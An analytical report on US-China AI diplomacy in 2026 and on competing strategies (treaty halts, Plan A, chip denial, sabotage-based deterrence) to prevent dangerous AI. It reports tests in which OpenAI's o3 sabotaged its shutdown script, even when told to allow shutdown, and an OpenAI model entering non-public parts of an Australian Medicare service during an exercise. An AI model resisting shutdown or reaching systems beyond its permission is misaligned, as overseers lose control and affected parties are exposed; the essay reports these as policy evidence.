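The next attempt began when US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more openness between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a proposed mechanism for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had held the Geneva talks two years earlier.

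Trump wrote publicly on 24 September that super intelligence, his administration's term for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The same day, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Xi's statement sounded different from the position Trump attributed to China, which is a reason for caution about later agreements that only one side has described.

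The summit did produce a written result. The American version is in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key sentences of both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
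| The dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two versions match closely enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. The oddest difference is that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese government kept calling it AI. This is harmless if both names mean the same thing, but it would matter if American officials came to think the channel was only for the most advanced systems while Chinese officials expected to hear about any AI.

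The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This matters because the two presidents' friendship won't outlast their time in office. In Shenzhen that November, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

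### What the incident channel would have to do

By mid-November neither the US nor China had said who would staff the channel, which incidents it covered or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

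A recent case shows how hard it will be to set a threshold for reporting intrusions by AI models. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing would have wanted to know at once that no American agency had sent it. But if Washington had to report every such intrusion, it would regularly tell its main rival about weaknesses in American models and security.

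The recipient also has to believe the message. Suppose China discovers an American AI agent in a military network and thinks there is a 40% chance that it is an attack. Washington says it was an accident. If American officials would always say this after an accident, but only half the time after a deliberate attack, China should lower its estimate to 25%. If they would say it every time in both cases, the estimate should stay at 40%. If they also supply records that an attacker could convincingly fake only one time in ten, it should fall to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a telephone line is much more useful when each side has agreed in advance what evidence it will provide.

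Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These exchanges could help engineers on each side recognise an accident. They would also require some trust, and Chan warns there may be too little of it.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a step towards shared tests, but this was an American expectation that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include.

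It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November during an hour-long meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If the round did not take place, the governments missed the only date on AI that they had set in September.

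After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he also said they had not discussed what the minimum was. The phrase so far has no agreed content. It was still a change of tone for Trump, who had not wanted any new guardrails in September, but he also said on the day of the meeting that he would not allow strong regulation.

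Bessent described something more specific on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in three places, and each version of the understanding is different:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

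If a commander sends out a hundred armed drones that then choose their own targets for six hours, the attack breaks the first version of the promise. It may break the second, depending on whether a hundred drones count as major. It satisfies the third, since a human launched the operation. The Pentagon's directive already permits this kind of attack, so the United States could accept the loosest version without changing anything.

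No text of the understanding appears to be public. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of late November, neither side had explained how it would work. Checking compliance would be very hard, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the target.

### Whether channels lead to limits

Optimists about this record can point to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct teletype link on 20 June 1963 and signed the test ban on 5 August. On this view, rivals start with easy agreements, learn to deal with each other and then move on to limits. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant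 George Chen argues similarly that an easy deal on farm goods can "build more mutual trust" before the United States and China turn to subjects such as AI and chips.

The US-Soviet hotline did not lead to the test ban that soon followed it in 1963, since negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 probably made both agreements easier to reach. The superpowers did not agree until 1971 which nuclear accidents each would report immediately to the other, and the AI channel has no such list yet.

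Hotlines between the United States and China have a less encouraging record. The two countries agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, and neither led to limits on weapons. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Whether the promises cost anything

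A more sceptical reading is that the leaders agree only to promises that require no sacrifice. We can test this by asking what each government would have to do differently after making a promise. The Lima statement required no change from Washington, which had already made human control over nuclear use its policy in 2022. The dialogue requires meetings. The channel could be burdensome if it worked, but the governments have not yet committed to reporting any particular event. The Shenzhen understanding might constrain both armies or neither, depending on which of Bessent's versions is right.

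The American government's actions that week also fit this reading. It announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, and he is right that two countries can compete to build the best AI while both keep humans in charge of their weapons. They can't so easily compete while slowing down together, which may be why they chose weapons as the subject.

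Promises that are easy to make can still be useful. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state that put the danger of an advance at 30% would hold back if it thought its rival at least 41% likely to do the same. Talks that raised its estimate of that likelihood from 35% to 45% would change its decision. But talks can do this only if a state that secretly planned to race would behave differently in them from one that planned to hold back. A state planning to race would willingly attend a dialogue, but it would be less willing to publish a list of incidents it must report, or to admit an accident before anyone else found out.

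On this evidence, the sceptical reading fits the record better than the hopeful one, though the record only goes back about ten weeks, to the September summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the channel has a list of reportable incidents and named staff some months after that, the sceptics' case will be weaker.

### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will accept binding rules on AI until a crisis makes doing nothing clearly worse politically than coordinating. It argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its companies by treaty, since it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller countries mostly want access to the technology and don't want to annoy its suppliers. Governments also lack the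 staff and computing power to judge models for themselves, and increasingly disagree about basic facts.

The main reason to want an agreement is that American law cannot slow down a Chinese company, which the argument about the United States does not address. The argument about China depends on how inspectors would work. If the neutral data centres that Harack describes proved secure, they would keep model weights hidden from a rival. These two objections make an agreement look more possible in principle than Chatham House suggests, but neither explains why governments would hurry to reach one.

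Past crises have produced some agreements quickly. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and Swedish instruments detected the radiation first. By that September, states had adopted a convention that requires them to give early notice of nuclear accidents, but not to build fewer reactors. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out of it. A crisis creates demand for action, but how governments respond depends on what they already want and have ready.

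An AI crisis could also make the United States and China less willing to cooperate. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, many Americans would call it an act of war, and a president who proposed a joint treaty that month would look weak. A very large first disaster might leave no functioning governments to negotiate.

Chatham House expects government attention to AI to change within about 24 months, but it does not predict an agreement by any date. The scenario *AI 2027* has a branch in which Washington and Beijing reach a deal in July 2028, when both already have superhuman AI to advise them. The scenario is meant to show how events might unfold, so the date is more an illustration than a prediction.

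Governments that wait for a crisis would also have very few options when it came. Harack and colleagues consider years of work on verification necessary. If nobody had done that work when a disaster in 2028 persuaded both powers to accept strict limits, the main limit that states could verify straight away would be switching the chips off.

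## Treaties, denial of technology and deterrence compared

If the United States or China decided that dialogue was not enough, it would have three main ways to stop the other from building dangerous AI. It could negotiate limits, cut off the chips and tools the other needs, or threaten to wreck any project that went too far. Advocates have worked out each strategy in some detail, and much of their disagreement is about China.

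### A treaty that halts development

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted the strictest treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team believes companies will be able to build superintelligence before they know how to align it. Its treaty would halt progress until someone knows how, which could take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council. To bring in other countries, they would offer security and access to AI infrastructure or apply sanctions.

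The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The limit for the ban is well below today's frontier. It is a hundredth of California's threshold, and training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

With a limit this low, someone with a few thousand hidden chips could quickly break the agreement. At the training rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, and a site of that size is roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would take about five years to break the limit with 16 chips.

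Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think a compute limit would soon be useless without such restrictions, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that requirement about sevenfold by itself. Their draft agreement would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification, but would allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

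Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. A state caught working on superintelligence would face diplomacy and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt the work, presumably including force.

All this requires governments to be far more frightened than they are. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that armies want the very abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. That is a strong objection to a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test, since a general may welcome that result. The objection matters less if leaders believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, because an army has no use for a weapon it can't control.

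The draft also lets the world keep its chips so that people can go on using AI. A country that openly quit could therefore start training at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take it a decade or more if states had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. They accepted the greater danger to win more support for the agreement.

### A treaty that slows development

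In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, made a more permissive proposal called *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Under Plan A, as one of its contributors summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. In 2035 they stop at about the level of the best human experts and put vast numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment. They start again in 2040, or later if alignment doesn't look solved by then.

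MIRI would ban much AI research, whereas Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models, though not the finished weights or what customers type. Outsiders could then spot dangerous methods, and no company or country could get far ahead by keeping a discovery secret. But secret projects could read the same publications. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38% of progress would leak to them in usable form, compared with 7% under the tightest secrecy. The plan therefore gets most of its progress from adding computing power, because inspectors can guard chips better than ideas.

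That extra computing power would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Under the plan it grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research five times faster, which is the plan's estimate, progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

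The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, and the owners would destroy the chips before leaving. Both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, ideally without fighting.

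Forethought doubts that a government would go through with this. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres being used to break the deal, because it would then lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. Forethought sympathises with the plan but would begin by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later far more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them.

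*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that it also lacks a procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators consider a Chinese discovery too dangerous to use, and Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. One of the plan's authors replied that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present and that the group would welcome a better procedure. A better procedure will be hard to find because two countries can't break a tie by voting, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote a reluctant government.

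Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group that wrote Plan A, gives it poor odds in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group puts the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. A colleague estimates a 50% chance that any international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the annual risk is constant, it is about 7%, and a slowdown has a one-in-four chance of lasting 20 years. These estimates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a halt meant to last several decades would probably end early.

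### Denying China the means

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject treaties of either kind. Michaela Dodge is a defence researcher and Michael Hochberg a physicist who has founded several chip companies. Their argument has four premises:

1. China would cheat on an agreement, while American courts would make the United States keep it.
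2. Inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles.
3. The United States and its allies control inputs that China can't soon replace.
4. If the United States cuts off those inputs and moves fast, it will stay ahead.

They conclude that Washington should deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent as broadly as it can, without asking for China's consent.

Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements, and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, as evidence of cheating. But Soviet cheating was worst where nobody could check, and MIRI's draft and Plan A both assume that China will cheat if it can. Cheating is therefore a decisive objection to these plans only if inspectors would miss it. Dodge and Hochberg also think that China badly wants AI arms control because it is behind, which is hard to reconcile with its dismissal of the pacing proposals in September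 2026 as a "Cold War tactic".

The same model can draft a legal brief, plan a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no visible change for an inspector to find. This is a good argument against a treaty on how states use AI. It is weaker against limits on training, because inspectors can count chips and large data centres. Denial also depends on counting chips, since officials who don't know where chips have gone can't keep them from China. However, denial tolerates more error than a treaty does. If a tenth of the restricted chips leak, the controls still keep most of them out of China, but a treaty partner might mistake the same leak for a secret programme.

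The third premise is true for now. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, which would leave between a quarter and a half of the advantage after a decade. They think good enforcement could extend the half-life to ten years but describe today's enforcement as leaky. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going.

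Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, illicitly bought chip parts from TSMC through two obscure Chinese firms, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. Partly for that reason, older estimates of Huawei's output in a single year ranged from 200,000 to more than 700,000 AI chips. China is still far behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

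Yet Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are at most months behind American ones. Kokotajlo thinks this is because Chinese companies copy American ideas, train on the outputs of American models and probably benefit from spying. If so, the fourth premise is doubtful, because faster American progress also gives Chinese companies more to copy. Denial would have to keep ideas as well as chips from reaching them.

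The United States has not applied denial consistently enough to show what it can achieve. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and other companies sell high-end chips to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. In January 2026, the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, officials reminded exporters that the licence requirement also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The reminder responded to questions about whether subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips without licences (Quartz, 2026).

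Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need licences for advanced chips, though companies with American headquarters are exempt.

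This rule may hurt Chinese AI developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Denial also needs other countries' help. The supply accord that nine governments concluded in November 2026 will support denial only if its members turn away Chinese customers, which would cost their own companies sales.

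China can also retaliate. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue that American control of chips and Chinese control of rare earths, metals that many industries need, let each country do the other serious economic damage. Neither country has used this power in full, and Natalucci and Rebucci think mutual vulnerability now prevents further decoupling. If they are right, the United States can't restrict everything Dodge and Hochberg want it to without serious damage to its own economy.

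The largest gap in the argument is safety at home. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They still recommend going as quickly as possible. In the invented example of the testing rule, the rival had a 20% chance of leading, and the home country had a 10% chance of an accident if it led. Even if denial halved the rival's chance to 10%, the overall risk would rise if haste pushed the home country's accident risk above about 11%.

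### Whether denial spoils a later bargain

Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. They may have increased hostility, but he worries more about smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where smuggled chips are, it can't prove to the US government that they aren't being used in a secret project, even when both governments want a deal. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

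Some also fear that controls will push China to build its own chip industry, over which the United States would have no leverage. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China already expects Washington to cut it off at any time and will pursue self-sufficiency regardless. If so, strict controls would slow China's AI while adding little to its push for self-sufficiency, and China has more reason to negotiate if it doubts it can catch up.

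This works only if there is something to negotiate. Under Dodge and Hochberg's policy, China would gain nothing from restraint, because the restrictions would stay whatever it did. Denial is more useful in negotiations if Washington says what would end the restrictions and makes the offer before Chinese factories can supply the withheld technology. Remote computing may be the safest thing to offer, because the United States could cut off access to rented chips the day China broke a treaty, but could not do the same with chips China had imported. The November rule makes this offer possible because it requires licences that Washington can grant or refuse.

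### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. A state that races to superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and has them at its mercy if it doesn't. Its rivals have good reason to stop the project either way, and data centres are easy to sabotage. A government that understands this won't try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dared attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

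They describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying and moves to secret attacks that corrupt a training run or make its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants follow, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre underground would not help much, because it could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

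The nuclear analogy partly holds. The 1972 limits on missile defences kept each superpower vulnerable to the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas this strategy requires a state to attack first, based on a judgement about what a rival's software might become. The strategy is closer to Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007. States also sometimes let a rival's dangerous project succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

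Radar can show that missiles are in the air. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that detecting an AI attack would instead require a panel of experts, who are notorious for disagreeing, to agree that one might be under way. The dangerous step could be a new algorithm, which would leave the data centre looking exactly as it did the day before.

Red lines are hard to draw because companies automate their research gradually, so a bid for dominance has no clear starting point. A rival may respond too late if it waits for certainty, or destroy an ordinary business if it acts early. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers, so deterrence needs much of the same verification as a treaty.

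Covert sabotage can fail as a warning because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons. That gives saboteurs cover, but a government that blames its failed run on faulty chips will try again. The strategy also asks companies to protect their models' weights from terrorists, and better security would make sabotage by states harder too.

An attack could also start a war. If each of two countries had an independent 1% chance each year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be 18%. The 1% is invented, but the nuclear false alarms described earlier happened even though the signals were far clearer. Plan A's exposed data centres carry a similar danger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that in a crisis each side might rush to destroy or seize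 them for fear of losing the chance.

Despite these problems, governments can't decline this strategy, because states can already sabotage data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections.

### Why China might or might not want a limit

In public, China asks for international cooperation, shared technology and a larger role in writing the rules. Its actions show its priorities more clearly: the government has put its domestic chip industry first, even though Chinese AI companies wanted the best chips they could get. In September 2025 its internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When Trump offered better chips that December, the Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude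 the chips from subsidy programmes.

China's leaders would probably have taken every chip on offer if they had expected superintelligence to decide everything by 2028. They may have turned some down because they feared depending on a supplier that could cut them off, but the choice fits Kokotajlo's impression that they think time is on their side and don't take loss of control very seriously. He doubts they will want a deal as long as they hold both views.

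Their confidence has some basis. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China produces more electricity, batteries and industrial robots than the United States. Chinese leaders may also think they can recover from an eight-month lag. Kokotajlo expects China to become interested in a deal if it concludes that America's advantage in computing power will keep China behind. He thinks the United States may be more reluctant, because countries in the lead tend to think things are going well. A deal is therefore most likely when neither side is confident of winning, or when both fear the technology more than they fear each other.

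The terms of a deal matter as much as the mood. Plan A would give China the leading companies' methods and raise its share of the world's computing power from about 8% to 20% by 2040, while the American share would fall from 80% to 35%. Beijing might well accept that. Forethought worries about these terms because China would be far better placed to win the race if the deal collapsed. MIRI's proposed halt would give China less, but it would stop the Americans from extending their lead.

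### What each strategy needs and risks

| Strategy | What must be true of China | Time it could buy | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | It fears superintelligence enough to accept inspectors and research bans | Decades, if it lasts | The race resumes without the American lead |
| Plan A | It fears superintelligence or expects to lose the race | About ten years | A much faster race against a stronger China, unless both sides destroy their new data centres |
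| Denial | It can't make, smuggle or rent enough chips, and won't retaliate severely | No delay for the leader, perhaps a longer American lead | China has its own chips and less reason to cooperate |
| Deterrence | It believes American threats and doesn't misread American projects | Unknown, since one missed project or false alarm could end it | Sabotage, war or an unnoticed superintelligence |

The times in the table measure different things. A treaty gives everyone more time to make AI safe, while denial gives the United States more time before China catches up. The time gained by denial reduces the risk of an accident only if American companies spend it on safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause with no agreement would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years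 before someone else caught up.

The strategies overlap more than their advocates' disputes suggest. MIRI's draft uses export controls against outsiders, Plan A relies on a threat of destruction, and Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections. Only Dodge and Hochberg rule out combining their approach with an agreement. All the strategies work better if governments know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record each high-end chip's owner and every resale, and software that lets a chip detect when it has crossed a forbidden border. A government could start on these measures before choosing a strategy.

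Kokotajlo now also thinks that Plan A puts the steps in the wrong order, and that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One rule he suggests would make frontier companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that research and training now use about half. He thinks the rule might slow progress by 25% to 50%, and that China would gain only a little ground because it copies so much from American companies. Some one-sided rules made matters worse in Gan's model, which is a reason for caution. But this rule would be easy to check and reverse, and it would show within a year or two whether Chinese progress slows when American progress does.

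## Dangers that a working agreement could create

Even if every party kept an agreement, governments would run it, and Tabarrok complained that their incentives make them part of the danger. They would decide where chips may go, who may do which research, and when to attack a suspected cheat. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. Some apply to pauses that fail or come too early, but several would apply even to a pause that held.

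### Monitoring that serves repression

In November 2026, after Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*). *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

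Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse their draft treaty's measures to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. But they point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that banning one more technology would not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear treaties did not.

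The comparison works well for chips, since an inspector who counts them learns little about anyone's private life, but it is less reassuring for researchers. The FBI watched Robert Oppenheimer for years, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away his security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. An AI agreement would subject thousands or tens of thousands of people to interviews and intelligence gathering, some of whom would be critics of their own government.

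Monitoring could also spread to the general public. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in about six years a home computer a tenth as fast as an H100 could match today's 10²⁴-operation training run with a year of computing. In about ten years, it could do the same for a 10²⁶-operation run. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The research ban in their draft is its most repressive part, but it would also spare the public this monitoring by slowing the fall in required computation.

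They also reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than inspections would, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. But a cap on training would not stop a government from using existing models for surveillance, so citizens would still need legal protection from their own state.

### Exempted state programmes

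A government could also accept limits on its companies while exempting its armed forces. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention already exempt defence. Bostrom expects such an exemption to push work from civilian companies into the military, which would put more emphasis on destructive uses, reduce democratic oversight, increase the danger of AI-enabled coups and perhaps make alignment work less competent.

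Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that forbids governments as well as companies to build superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that a verified ban on all new frontier systems might avoid this problem. But inspectors would need access to military bases and intelligence agencies, where states have the most secrets to protect. An agreement that covered only commercial data centres would be much easier to sign but would leave the most dangerous work with the least oversight.

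A state could also run a secret programme in breach of the agreement. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the plan's prediction that competent inspectors would defeat a covert Chinese project. The plan also compares today's situation to "a bunch of covert AGI projects in frontier companies". The comparison holds for secrecy, but frontier companies have competitors, customers and employees who can resign and complain in public, while a military laboratory may have none of these. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who feared a covert project might have to choose between tolerating that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

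### War over a suspected site

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a ban needs strict enforcement. Military enforcement could start a war over a mistake. In March 2003, UN nuclear inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspectors had been right, so better monitoring would not have prevented that war.

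Even good monitoring would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it covers 2,000 innocent data centres, each with a 0.5% chance of looking suspicious in a given year. That makes ten false alarms a year. If a secret project appears once a decade and monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting it, fewer than 1% of alarms are real. Suppose surprise inspections then clear 99% of the innocent sites that were flagged and none of the guilty ones. Bombing a site that was still under suspicion would then hit an innocent one slightly more than half the time.

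States would also have less time to check as a pause went on, because growing computing power shortens the response window, as Gan showed. Forethought suggests that as chips accumulate under Plan A, states might programme highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. Automatic strikes would make the threat more believable, but they would remove the kind of human doubt that stopped the Soviet false alarm of 1983 from going further.

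Supporters can reply that rivals may attack each other's data centres even without an agreement, and would then have no inspectors to correct a false suspicion. That is right for the United States and China. But a treaty could create a reason to attack a small country that poses little threat today.

### What builds up during a pause

Chips and ideas could keep accumulating during a pause in training. Many writers call this an overhang, and it could let developers advance much faster when the pause ends. New ideas would be hard to prevent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow the invention of better algorithms, and recommends combining such limits with legal measures.

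Plan A has an unusual version of this problem, because companies would publish even the methods that regulators then banned. Forethought points out that a state that broke the deal could use all of them at once. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If an uncontrolled race was 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster one could add little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual and the risk near 10%, the banned methods could cause the intelligence explosion that the agreement was meant to prevent.

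Experience with other technologies gives little support to the fear of an overhang, a jump in AI capabilities after a pause ends. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that there are none. However, few technologies have faced a ban while their main input doubled every six months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses whether a developer would catch up to where it would have been without the pause or resume its old rate of progress. A jump would occur only if the developer caught up.

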